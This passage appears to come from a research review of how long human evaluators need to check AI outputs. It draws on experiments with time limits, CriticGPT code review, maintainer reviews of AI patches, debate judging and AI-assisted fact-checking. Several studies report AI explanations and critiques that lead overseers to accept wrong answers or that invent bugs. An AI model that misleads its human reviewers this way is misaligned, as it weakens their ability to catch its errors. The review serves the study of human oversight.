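2. By the time the worker presses the key, the dog has gone. In a test with 1,000 workers, the delay averaged 378 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 92, so the press usually comes three or four pictures late.
3. The computer treats each press as evidence about the pictures shown around 400 milliseconds earlier. It gives most weight to the likeliest one and less to its neighbours, following a normal curve.
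4. Other workers see the same pictures in different random orders. A picture that happened to be next to the dog in one stream will probably be far from it in the next, so over several workers the evidence piles up on the dog.
5. The computer labels a picture as a dog if its total passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but misses more dogs.

Five workers at this speed spend half a second in total on each picture. The usual arrangement, three workers at their own pace, takes about five seconds in total. The table compares the two. "Right" is the share of labelled pictures that show the thing, and "found" is the share of pictures showing it that were labelled.

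| What people looked for | Own pace: right | Own pace: found | Rapid: right | Rapid: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 99% | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| A person riding a motorcycle | 97% | 99% | 98% | 83% |
| People eating breakfast | 93% | 89% | 90% | 74% |

The rapid method produces more false negatives but hardly any extra false positives. Someone collecting dog pictures from the internet can accept missing some, because there are always more to find. With ten workers per picture instead of five, the method found 96% of the targets and was still five times as fast as the usual method. It also worked for text, though more slowly. Workers needed a quarter of a second per tweet to spot positive tweets, and two seconds per article to spot articles on a given topic.

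But the method did badly when Krishna and colleagues asked people to press the key for pictures that did *not* contain a dog. At a tenth of a second per picture, workers found only 31% of them, and the researchers had to slow the stream to half a second per picture to reach 90%. People can notice a dog at a glance, but they have to look over the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Accepting a program is more like ruling out a dog, because the reviewer has to be sure the program has no errors.

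Averaging over people also works only if they miss different things. Suppose five evaluators each check the same wrong program for three minutes, and it is rejected if any of them finds the fault. As in the earlier search model example, each has a 0.2 chance per minute of finding a fault they can recognise.

| Faults the evaluators cannot recognise | Missed by one evaluator | Missed by all five |
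|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 5% |
| 30%, different for each evaluator | 68% | 15% |
| 30%, the same for everyone | 68% | 33% |

In the first row, five people with three minutes each do as well as one person with fifteen. In the last row, even a hundred people would miss 30% of the faults. The evaluators in the ten-minute programming experiment tended to make the same mistakes, which suggests that judging programs is closer to the last row than judging dog pictures is. Random order corrects for late key presses and lapses of attention, but it doesn't help with a fault that nobody thinks to test for.

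### Judging whether news is true

Judging headlines is closer to judging an AI's answer, since both involve deciding whether a short text is true. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 Americans 32 real headlines each, half true and half false. Half the participants had six seconds per headline, and the rest had no limit.

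The time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6%. Sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well people tell true headlines from false ones, fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, to nearly the same degree, so the hurried group accepted more false headlines and rejected more true ones.

Three percentage points is a small loss, but the limit was also mild. In a pilot with no limit, half of the answers took less than 6.9 seconds, so a six-second limit gave many people only slightly less time than they would have used. The experiment did not test how well people could do if they spent ten minutes looking up the facts.

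Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, used actual AI outputs. For two weeks, their server sent 110 students three news items a day, soon after the BBC or the German broadcaster Tagesschau published them. Each student saw either the original item, a faithful paraphrase by OpenAI's GPT-4, or a false version by the same model, and rated how likely it was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. Some items disappeared after seven seconds, after which students could take as long as they liked to answer. Other items stayed on the screen.

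With the seven-second limit, students believed the false items more, rating them 0.22 points higher. The gap between their ratings of true and false items, about 1.1 points without the limit, shrank by a quarter. As in Sultan and colleagues' experiment, people became worse at telling true from false, but here their ratings of the true items did not change significantly.

The two studies are hard to compare because one collected yes-or-no verdicts and the other collected ratings. The hurried students also had to answer from memory, while the others could reread the text, so the difference may reflect forgetting as well as hurried reading. The false items came from a 2024 model. A current model might write false news that unhurried readers also believe, in which case a longer limit would help less.

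*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* found a similar pattern when people had 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Their sensitivity was lower at 2 and 4 seconds than at 10. With only 2 seconds, they correctly judged 58% of the pairs showing different people, while their accuracy on pairs showing the same person changed little. The difference between the two kinds of pair fell just short of statistical significance.

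In all three experiments, hurried people accepted more of what they should have rejected, but only Sultan and colleagues' experiment clearly showed them also rejecting more of what they should have accepted. One possible reason is that rejecting a false item often means noticing a specific flaw, and someone who runs out of time before finding one will accept the item.

### Hurrying with AI advice

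An evaluator usually sees the AI's answer before forming their own view. Swaroop and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept that answer. Participants chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Some saw the AI's recommendation at the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be the best choice 60% of the time, a workable but inferior choice 20% of the time, and wrong 20% of the time. They defined overreliance as how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was inferior or wrong.

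To create time pressure, a timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle and turned red at zero, but people could keep working after that. In the first experiment, everyone worked both with and without the timer. When advice was given at the start, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, 316 people each worked in only one condition, and the timer increased overreliance significantly. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first also relied on it more than those who saw it after answering.

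Hurrying did not lower the scores of people without advice. In the first experiment, they took 63 seconds per puzzle without the timer and 41 with it, and scored 0.58 and 0.59 out of 1. The comparison is rough because this group was small and some of them had already got used to hurrying. But it suggests that people take somewhat longer than they need, so a mild limit can speed them up without making them less accurate, and that the harm in this task came from hurrying with a wrong answer on the screen.

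Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how long people had to look at a problem at first and how long they had to make their final decision. People given longer for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. The effect of the initial viewing time depended on the task.

The results are compatible if hurried people stick with whatever answer they had first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that advice acts as an anchor, and that people need time to move away from it. In their experiment, the anchor was the AI's answer, so hurry increased agreement with the AI. Cao and colleagues report that people tended to stay with their own initial response, so extra time would have given them a chance to reconsider it in light of the advice. If this is right, asking evaluators for their own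 rough answer before showing them the AI's should make short limits less harmful, although it would also use up some of the time allowed.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) had the longest time limits. The researchers gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay recommending a decision on a civic question. People could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essays were scored mainly by how many good arguments from the documents each one included.

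People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the essays of people who began alone but did little for the others. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents, which suggests they had not read them closely. The groups rated their own critical thinking about equally, so participants did not seem to notice the difference.

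These participants were writing essays rather than checking answers, but an evaluator who starts from an AI's answer is in a similar position to a participant who starts with the chatbot. Evaluators who spend the extra time rereading the answer instead of working through the evidence may catch few more errors in 30 minutes than in 10. If an experiment gave evaluators the AI's answer first and found that their error rate did not fall with more time, it would not show that the task needs only ten minutes, because people who began with the evidence might still be improving.

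### Where seconds stop mattering

| Task | Time allowed | What more time changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a category for a picture (Cheng and colleagues) | 0.5 to 5 seconds | Differences from the same person's unhurried answers fell from 82% to 3% |
| Matching faces (*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*) | 2 to 10 seconds | Sensitivity was higher at 10 seconds than at 2 or 4 |
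| Judging headlines (Sultan and colleagues) | 6 seconds or no limit | Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.7% |
| Judging relevance (*Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing*) | 15 to 60 seconds | No significant change in quality |
| Writing an essay from documents (Zhi and colleagues) | 10 or 30 minutes | Much better essays from people who began alone, little change for the rest |

In the first four tasks, people used only what was on the screen or what they already knew. Once they had recognised a face, remembered a news event or spotted a relevant paragraph, there was little left to find. The essay writers had to read several documents, decide which to trust and combine them, so with twenty more minutes they had new material to work with. Questions about long stories seem to fall in between. In the debate pilot, accuracy barely changed between 60 and 120 seconds, but people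 who had time to read the whole story did far better.

When a curve levels off, it is therefore more likely to have reached a true ceiling on a relevance task than on a task where reading or reasoning helps.

Checking a program involves both kinds of work. Some faults are visible in a single line, such as a misspelt name or a step that reads past the end of a list. If checking a line took about 5.5 seconds, as long as finding a spelling mistake in a sentence, checking 300 lines would take about 27 minutes, and a skilled evaluator who knows where to look could be much quicker. Other faults appear only when an evaluator considers two or more lines together. A 300-line program has nearly 45,000 pairs of lines, too many to check one by one, so finding such a fault depends on understanding the program or thinking of the right test.

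In the ten-minute experiment, faults visible in a single line became rarer after training. Experiments that give evaluators only seconds are least informative about the kind of faults that remain.

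## Long, untimed and assisted checking

If finding the remaining faults takes understanding or a well-chosen test, the obvious remedy is to give evaluators much more time or better tools. Several research groups have let people check AI outputs with no time limit or a very generous one, and some have also given them AI help. None of these groups randomly assigned people to a long or short limit, so their results cannot extend the error-time curves, but they do show which errors remain when people have plenty of time.

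### Fifty minutes per code review

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, with the contractors OpenAI was already paying to judge ChatGPT's answers. One contractor inserted a subtle bug into an answer and wrote a description of it. Another contractor then reviewed the altered code. Raters who did not know who or what had written each review decided whether it mentioned the planted bug.

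The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Code answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens, or perhaps 30 to 40 lines, which works out to more than a minute per line.

Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Under the simplest search model, an evaluator who could recognise every fault would miss only about 2% of them after 50 minutes, at the slow rate estimated for the RLHF-trained programs in the ten-minute experiment. The contractors must have missed far more than that for CriticGPT and ChatGPT to beat them so clearly.

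McAleese and colleagues offer three explanations, in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, such as how a particular Python library behaves, and some bugs were hard to spot. A longer time limit would do little about any of these. The contractors could already have kept going after their first few comments. They could also have read a library's manual, but they would first have had to suspect the line that needed checking.

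The short human reviews also mean that the comparison does not measure ability alone. A review that makes more claims is more likely to include the planted bug, and in the training data the models' critiques were about twice as long as people's. They also contained many more trivial complaints and invented bugs. In signal detection terms, some of the models' lead came from a lower threshold for reporting faults. However, the contractors who planted the bugs were asked to choose ones that a model critic missed at least once in three attempts, which should have favoured the human reviewers.

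The size of the models' lead is out of date, because CriticGPT was based on GPT-4 and models have improved greatly since. The contractors' results are more likely to hold, since people are about as good at reviewing unfamiliar code now as they were then.

### Reviewing with a critic's help

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's review instead of writing one from scratch. They often deleted or kept its comments, and seldom added their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the model's. For code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the assisted reviews to the unassisted ones 60% of the time.

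A better review does not guarantee a more accurate verdict, and McAleese and colleagues also tested verdicts directly. They collected pairs of programs for hard competition problems. In each pair, one program passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run either one. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve it.

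The researchers think the critic was at a disadvantage because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct program for these problems, while the critic had one attempt to find what was wrong with each program. So the critiques usually missed the bug, and the contractors could not run tests to find it themselves. Having twice the time limit of the ten-minute experiment probably did little to make up for losing the ability to run the code.

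OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that an expert may be unable to judge an extremely complex answer even with a model's help, and that the work covered only errors that can be pointed out in one place. OpenAI later described CriticGPT as unsuitable for practical use. Its newer code reviewer can search the whole project and run code, so it can do some of the searching and testing that the contractors in the competition experiment could not.

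### Reviewers who know the project

The people who maintain a piece of software should be much less likely to lack the necessary knowledge. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed changes to the code). The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. All the AI patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

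The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They reviewed the patches much as they would in their ordinary work, except that they could not run their usual automatic checks. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the same projects had originally accepted.

The maintainers rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the AI patches, depending on the model, and 32% of the human ones. After adjusting for how strict they were with human work, METR estimates that they would still reject about half of the AI patches. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A rejection therefore does not always mean the tests had accepted an incorrect program.

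The AI patches date from 2024 and 2025, and the models had no chance to revise them after feedback, although human contributors normally do. METR does not treat the results as a limit on what the models could do.

The rejected human patches may matter more for anyone who wants to use such reviews as gold labels. The projects had originally accepted all the human patches, yet maintainers now rejected almost a third. Standards may have changed, and the lack of automatic checks may have made reviewers cautious. But on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many disagreements were about minor details. Expert reviewers with no time limit can disagree about whether a working patch is good enough.

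METR had the maintainers record how long each review took, but its report does not give the times. No one unfamiliar with the projects reviewed the same patches. The study therefore shows that experts can find faults that tests miss, but it does not separate the effect of their knowledge from that of the time they took.

### Judges who decide when to stop

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* let judges decide how much to hear. Two debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted from the story. After each round, the judge could ask for another or give a final verdict. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single expert who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer.

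Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. In 91% of cases they started between 45% and 55% sure of either answer, so nearly all of their accuracy came from what they heard. Each round could reveal at most about 1.8% of a typical story.

The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds they had requested. Like Wald's inspector, the judge was penalised for gathering more evidence, but the penalty was small. A judge who was 80% sure, and whose confidence matched their accuracy, would benefit from another round if they expected it to leave them about 83% sure. Judges were paid by the hour, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard.

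Some judges stopped too soon anyway. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had ended the session after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. Another 46% of the mistakes involved a debater who had the right answer but left out an important argument or piece of evidence. More rounds might have helped in those cases, but only if the debater had then thought of what was missing.

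Elapsed time would be a poor measure of effort here because participants could take their turns whenever they logged in. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which take around four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The judges also had to think and write replies, but they probably spent minutes rather than hours on each verdict.

The 84% is a better result than those of the timed debate studies, but any of several differences besides the lack of a tight time limit could explain it. In the timed studies, evaluators could search the story themselves, and the researchers were testing whether arguments added anything to quotations. Here, judges had no story, could question the debaters, and learned the right answer after each session. Most of the debaters came from a university debate team, and they replied to each other over several rounds. The 10-point advantage is also over a single, possibly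 dishonest adviser, which is a much weaker alternative than having the text.

### Help that makes checking slower

AI help made checking slower in an experiment reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). People recruited online judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. They could search the web, and trained fact-checkers provided the gold labels.

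The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people, while one group had no help. Across the groups, people completed about 14 ratings an hour, or roughly one every four minutes.

The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its own verdicts on them were right 60.5% of the time.

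| What people saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | Shortest |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change | Longest |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | Much longer |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% | Longer |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change | Longer |

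The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's full case did worse than chance when the AI was wrong, which cancelled out most of what they gained when it was right.

Every kind of help lengthened the task, but only the quotations improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. People took longest with the plain search results, perhaps because they had the most to read, and their accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. The quotations spared people the slow step of sorting useful results from useless ones, but still left the decision to them. Since the researchers tested nine kinds of help, one modest success could be partly luck.

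The benefit also didn't last. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with people who had more practice, unassisted accuracy on these sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly higher than accuracy with quotations in the first experiment. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. With practice, people had apparently learned to find much of what the quotations had shown them.

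The AI saved far more time by reducing the number of sentences people had to check. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and more often when it was more confident. Accepting its confident verdicts and having people check only the 280 doubtful sentences, with quotations and several people voting on each, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. In the same total hours, people could spend nearly seven times as long on each doubtful sentence as they could if they checked all 1,918.

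But even if that extra time let people judge all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would be only about 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences that no person would see. The confidence cut-off was also chosen using the same sentences on which the result was measured, so it might work less well on new ones.

### Explanations that save time

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that help can make checking faster. Their 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the researchers had substituted for the correct ones. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation from a language model told to justify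 the answer.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False positive rate (implied) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| False negative rate (implied) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Explanations nearly halved the time, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But people with explanations accepted an estimated 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share accepted by people with the whole article. The estimates in the last two rows are calculated from the other rows and assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because most answers were correct, and explanations made people better at accepting those. If half the answers had been wrong, the same acceptance rates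 would have given an error rate of about 31% with explanations and 18% with either alternative.

Sensitivity, calculated from these rates, is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanations. These rough figures, based on group averages, suggest that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, as with Ada, rather than much less able to tell right answers from wrong ones. A few explanations revealed that the answer was wrong, despite the instruction to justify it. Without those, people would probably have caught even fewer errors.

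The three paragraphs were a better trade-off. People took about 13 seconds less than with the whole article and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, although they rejected more correct ones. On answers that summarised or combined several parts of an article, the paragraphs seemed to lower accuracy, though not significantly, probably because they didn't always contain everything needed. The explanations clearly lowered accuracy on those answers. On simple facts, accuracy was similar in all three groups.

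More persuasive explanations do not necessarily save time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people used a table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation of it in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

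None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, and much of the overall increase in following the AI with explanations came from cases where it was wrong. People shown the extremely persuasive explanations took the longest to answer. Timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared, so the delay may reflect hesitation more than reading, though answer times in that group varied widely.

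More time could have helped these people only so much, because they were predicting an outcome rather than checking a text. A student's study hours and absences are not enough to tell whether the student passed, so someone who had thought about the table for an hour would still have been guessing to some extent, with or without a good explanation.

### What the next ten minutes would add

Extra time helps an evaluator who still has a useful step to take and knows how to take it, such as running another test, looking up a claim or reading the rest of a story. Jain and colleagues came close to testing this when they offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus slowed people by about the same amount whatever help they had.

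Without AI help, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI had got wrong, which also tended to be harder for people. Unassisted people could use the extra minutes to search further. The evidence is weak, because the result only just reached statistical significance and accuracy on all 280 sentences rose by less than two points. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained even less from working more slowly. They still did far worse than unassisted people on the sentences the AI had got wrong, and the gap was, if anything, wider with the bonus than without it.

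Evaluators with plenty of time may still not know where to look for errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that it had a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT picked out the more doubtful answers, and some reviewers may have accepted confident critiques of faults that weren't there. Still, a second review without a critique found few serious faults, so a longer first review might not have found many more.

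Telling evaluators where to look is not enough if they can't judge what they find. A reviewer who does not know a Python library may need its documentation, or an hour to learn how it works, before they can understand a comment about one of its functions. That hour could help, but only because the reviewer learns something they need, and no practical time limit would be long enough for a subject that takes years to learn.

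In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw only an AI explanation could not open the article, so they had nothing to compare the explanation with. Another ten minutes would have let them do little more than reread it. The group that could open the article took 20 seconds longer per judgement and caught nearly twice as many of the errors.

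## Checking times recorded in studies and workplaces

Most people who check AI outputs work without a timer and stop when they think they have seen enough. Recording their times with software costs much less than running experiments that assign time limits, and it captures the pace people choose for themselves. But the recorded times are hard to interpret, because slow and fast judgements usually come from different people and concern different outputs.

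### Fast and slow judgements of news

In *Interrupting the Chain*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,438 judgements from 504 people on news texts, some written by language models and others by people. For each text, participants moved three sliders to show whether they thought a person or a machine had written it, whether it was real or fake, and how well they knew the topic. Half of the judgements took 34 seconds or less, and 83% took less than a minute.

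The researchers split the judgements at the median time and compared the two halves.

| | 34 seconds or less | More than 34 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on real or fake | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Correct on person or machine | 47.8% | 56.4% |

With about 1,200 judgements in each half, gaps of seven to nine percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, the researchers did not run a test that accounts for each person making several judgements, and they call the comparison exploratory. They suggest that social media platforms could make people pause before sharing a story, for instance by imposing a short wait, but say their data only motivate this idea and do not show that it would work.

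A compulsory wait would help only if the extra time itself made slow judgements more accurate. Suppose that careful people get 80% of judgements right and careless people 60%, however long they take. If careful people make 70% of the slow judgements and 30% of the fast ones, then 74% of the slow judgements will be correct and 66% of the fast ones. That is about the gap Loth and colleagues found on real and fake news, but a wait would not improve accuracy in this invented example.

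Tiredness could produce a similar pattern. Participants' accuracy at detecting fake news fell from 71.2% on their first ten texts to 60.9% on texts 21 to 30. If people also sped up as they went on, the fast half would contain more of these late judgements, and some errors caused by tiredness would be attributed to haste. The decline is hard to interpret because the average participant judged fewer than five texts. The figure for texts 21 to 30 comes from the minority who continued that far, and they may have been worse at the task from the start.

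Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by comparing each person's fast and slow judgements from similar points in the session. They would still have to account for people choosing which texts to spend longer on.

### What people did with a ten-second wait

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, included a compulsory wait as a safeguard but did not test its effect. In the first part, 21 people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available to help. Roughly half were warned that an AI detection tool would analyse their writing. In the second part, 251 judges saw pairs of these pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and had to wait at least ten seconds before choosing the one they thought a human had written.

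Across 1,999 choices, the judges picked the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. In the fastest quarter of choices, each made in less than 10.6 seconds, the figure was 48.4%, which is close to chance. In the three slower quarters, it was between 55% and 57%.

The fastest judges therefore answered within about 0.6 seconds of the end of the ten-second wait. The page showed the first 150 words of each piece, and the two openings together take about 75 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. A person can read about 40 words in 10.6 seconds. The wait kept these judges on the page, but they could not have read much of either piece, and some may have read nothing. Anyone who used time spent as a measure of checking would still count ten seconds for each of them.

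The study can't show whether slower judges were more accurate, because most pairs had no correct answer. Both writers in a pair had access to the chatbot, and most of the pieces copied its output nearly word for word. The judges' choices show only whether they favoured the warned writers, which they did 54.1% of the time. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked their two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the overall figure drops to 52.1%. Some of what the slower judges noticed may therefore have been a real human style, which people who read only a line or two would miss.

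Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that the very fastest judgements are poor, as would be expected if many of them involved little reading. They give much weaker evidence about how much another 30 seconds would help someone who is already reading.

### When slower answers are worse

In many other records, slower answers are worse. For *More is not Always Better*, Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) gave 230 German students a standard reasoning test with no time limit. Each of its 36 puzzles is a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing, and the student has to work out the grid's rules and choose the missing shape from eight options. Overall, slower answers were right less often, although the researchers had expected the reverse because reasoning takes effort.

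Slow answers were much less likely to be right than quick ones when the puzzle was easy or the student was able. On hard puzzles, and among weaker students, the difference was smaller or even reversed. In Goldhammer and colleagues' explanation, an easy grid may have a single obvious rule, so someone still looking at it after a minute has probably misunderstood it. A hard grid can have up to five rules, which hardly anyone can find quickly, so someone who takes a long time may be making progress.

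The researchers also cite studies with similar results in other fields. Wrong answers to physics questions took longer than right ones, and eyewitnesses who identified the right person were much faster than those who picked someone innocent.

None of this means that people would do better if they hurried. Goldhammer and colleagues distinguish two relationships between time and accuracy that are easy to confuse. When the same person has less time for the same puzzle, accuracy is usually expected to fall. Across many people and puzzles, longer times can go with either higher or lower accuracy. A log of judging times can be used to estimate the second relationship, but someone setting a time limit needs to know the first.

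The two answers can have opposite signs. In the invented figures below, people judge 100 easy outputs and 100 hard ones. Taking longer raises the chance of a correct verdict by ten percentage points on both kinds, but people take longer mostly on the hard ones.

| | Fast judgements | Slow judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Easy outputs | 80 judgements, 85% correct | 20 judgements, 95% correct |
| Hard outputs | 20 judgements, 50% correct | 80 judgements, 60% correct |
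| All outputs | 100 judgements, 78% correct | 100 judgements, 67% correct |

A manager who shortened the time limit because of the bottom row would make every kind of judgement worse. Read alone, that row gives the false impression that slow judging lowers accuracy by 11 points.

The bottom row is still useful for choosing which verdicts to recheck. In this example, the slow half contains 33 of the 55 errors, so someone with time to recheck only half of the verdicts should recheck the slow ones. Smucker and Jethani (2012), in *Time to judge relevance as an indicator of assessor error*, proposed judging time as a sign of possible error. Judging time can indicate errors without causing them, much as a long hospital stay is a sign of serious illness.

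Whether to recheck slow verdicts or fast ones depends on the work. Among the news judgements that Loth and colleagues collected, the fast ones were worse. To find out which verdicts to recheck, a company would need reliable gold labels for a sample of its own evaluators' verdicts.

### Longer documents and harder ones

The obvious remedy is to compare judgements of equally difficult items, but difficulty is hard to measure, and length is a poor substitute for it.

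Villa and Halvey (2013), in *Is relevance hard work?*, asked 49 people to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Each person judged nine documents, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of relevance.

| Documents | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 63 seconds | 78% |
| Medium | 87 seconds | 75% |
| Long | 146 seconds | 79% |
| Not relevant | 101 seconds | 81% |
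| Relevant | 95 seconds | 68% |
| Highly relevant | 101 seconds | 83% |

People took more than twice as long to judge long documents as short ones, but were about equally accurate on both. They were least accurate on documents that were relevant but not highly so. They spent no longer on these than on the others, though they rated them as more mentally demanding. Perhaps the hard part was deciding how much a document must say about a topic to count as relevant, which more reading would not settle.

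People were equally accurate on long and short documents, but they adjusted their time to the length and probably stopped when they felt about equally sure. The equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that they could have judged the long documents in 63 seconds. Testing shorter times requires assigned limits, such as the 15, 30 and 60 seconds in Rahbariasl's experiment, where accuracy was 70%, 70% and 72%.

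Another approach is to ask people how difficult each judgement was, as Wang (2011) did in *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery*. Four law students and four students of library and information science each judged 400 documents, and software recorded the time. Judgements that people found harder took longer and were wrong more often. Both correlations were strong, but speed and accuracy were not correlated.

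This combination looks odd, but it is what we might see if extra time helped. Hard documents take longer and produce more errors, which by itself would make slow judgements less accurate. If the overall correlation is nevertheless zero, something must be pulling the other way, and one candidate is that time improves judgements of equally hard documents. Suppose that time and difficulty correlate at 0.5, difficulty and accuracy at −0.5, and time and accuracy at 0. The correlation between time and accuracy among equally difficult documents is then

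(0 − 0.5 × (−0.5)) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33.

Spending more time could therefore moderately improve accuracy even if a log shows no relation between the two. The calculation uses invented correlations and assumes that people's difficulty ratings are accurate, but a person may rate a document as difficult because they spent five minutes on it.

Rahbariasl's summary of the same study also shows that these correlations can vary by topic. Speed and accuracy had a slightly positive correlation on one of the four topics, a negative one on another, and none on the other two. A sample of eight people is too small to explain the differences.

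### Paid review of legal documents

The documents in Wang's study came from legal document review, which lawyers and contractors do for pay. In a lawsuit or government investigation, a company may have to hand over every record relevant to a request, and reviewers search large numbers of emails and memos to find them. The work resembles checking AI outputs in some ways, since reviewers make one judgement after another, their time costs money, and a missed document can affect the case.

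Rahbariasl reports that the eight students worked at speeds ranging from 13 to 83 documents an hour, which is more than four and a half minutes per document at the slowest and about 43 seconds at the fastest. A few documents took much longer than the rest, so an average speed is a poor guide to how long a typical document takes.

The law students and the other students each found 65% of the relevant documents on average, even though they had no deadline. The law students correctly dismissed 88% of the irrelevant documents and the other students 82%. Individual students found between 26% and 88% of the relevant documents on a single topic. These figures depend on gold labels, which are open to dispute in this field.

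Wang describes several larger reviews that show how much experienced reviewers disagree. In one, two professional teams re-reviewed 5,000 documents from the US government's investigation of Verizon's purchase of MCI. The teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, and with the original reviewers on 76% and 72%. Since the documents had no gold labels, these figures measure consistency, not accuracy.

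In another case, research teams could appeal against first-round verdicts to a senior lawyer, who reversed 79% of the appealed verdicts in 2008 and 91% in 2009. These reversals are not enough to work out how often reviewers made mistakes, because the teams appealed only against verdicts they thought were wrong, and most first-round verdicts never went to appeal.

Workplace averages can also mislead because they can include documents that no one read. Wang cites a study in which computer-assisted reviewers averaged three seconds per document. No one can judge a business email properly in three seconds, but these reviewers read only a small fraction of the documents, and software used their verdicts to sort the rest. If they read one document in 50, for example, a three-second average would allow two and a half minutes for each document they read.

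The same arithmetic applies to AI-written code. A company that divides its total reviewing hours by the amount of code its AI systems produce will get a very low figure if people read some changes closely and accept others based on automatic tests. The average would not show how long people spend on each change they review, or whether they chose the right changes to read.

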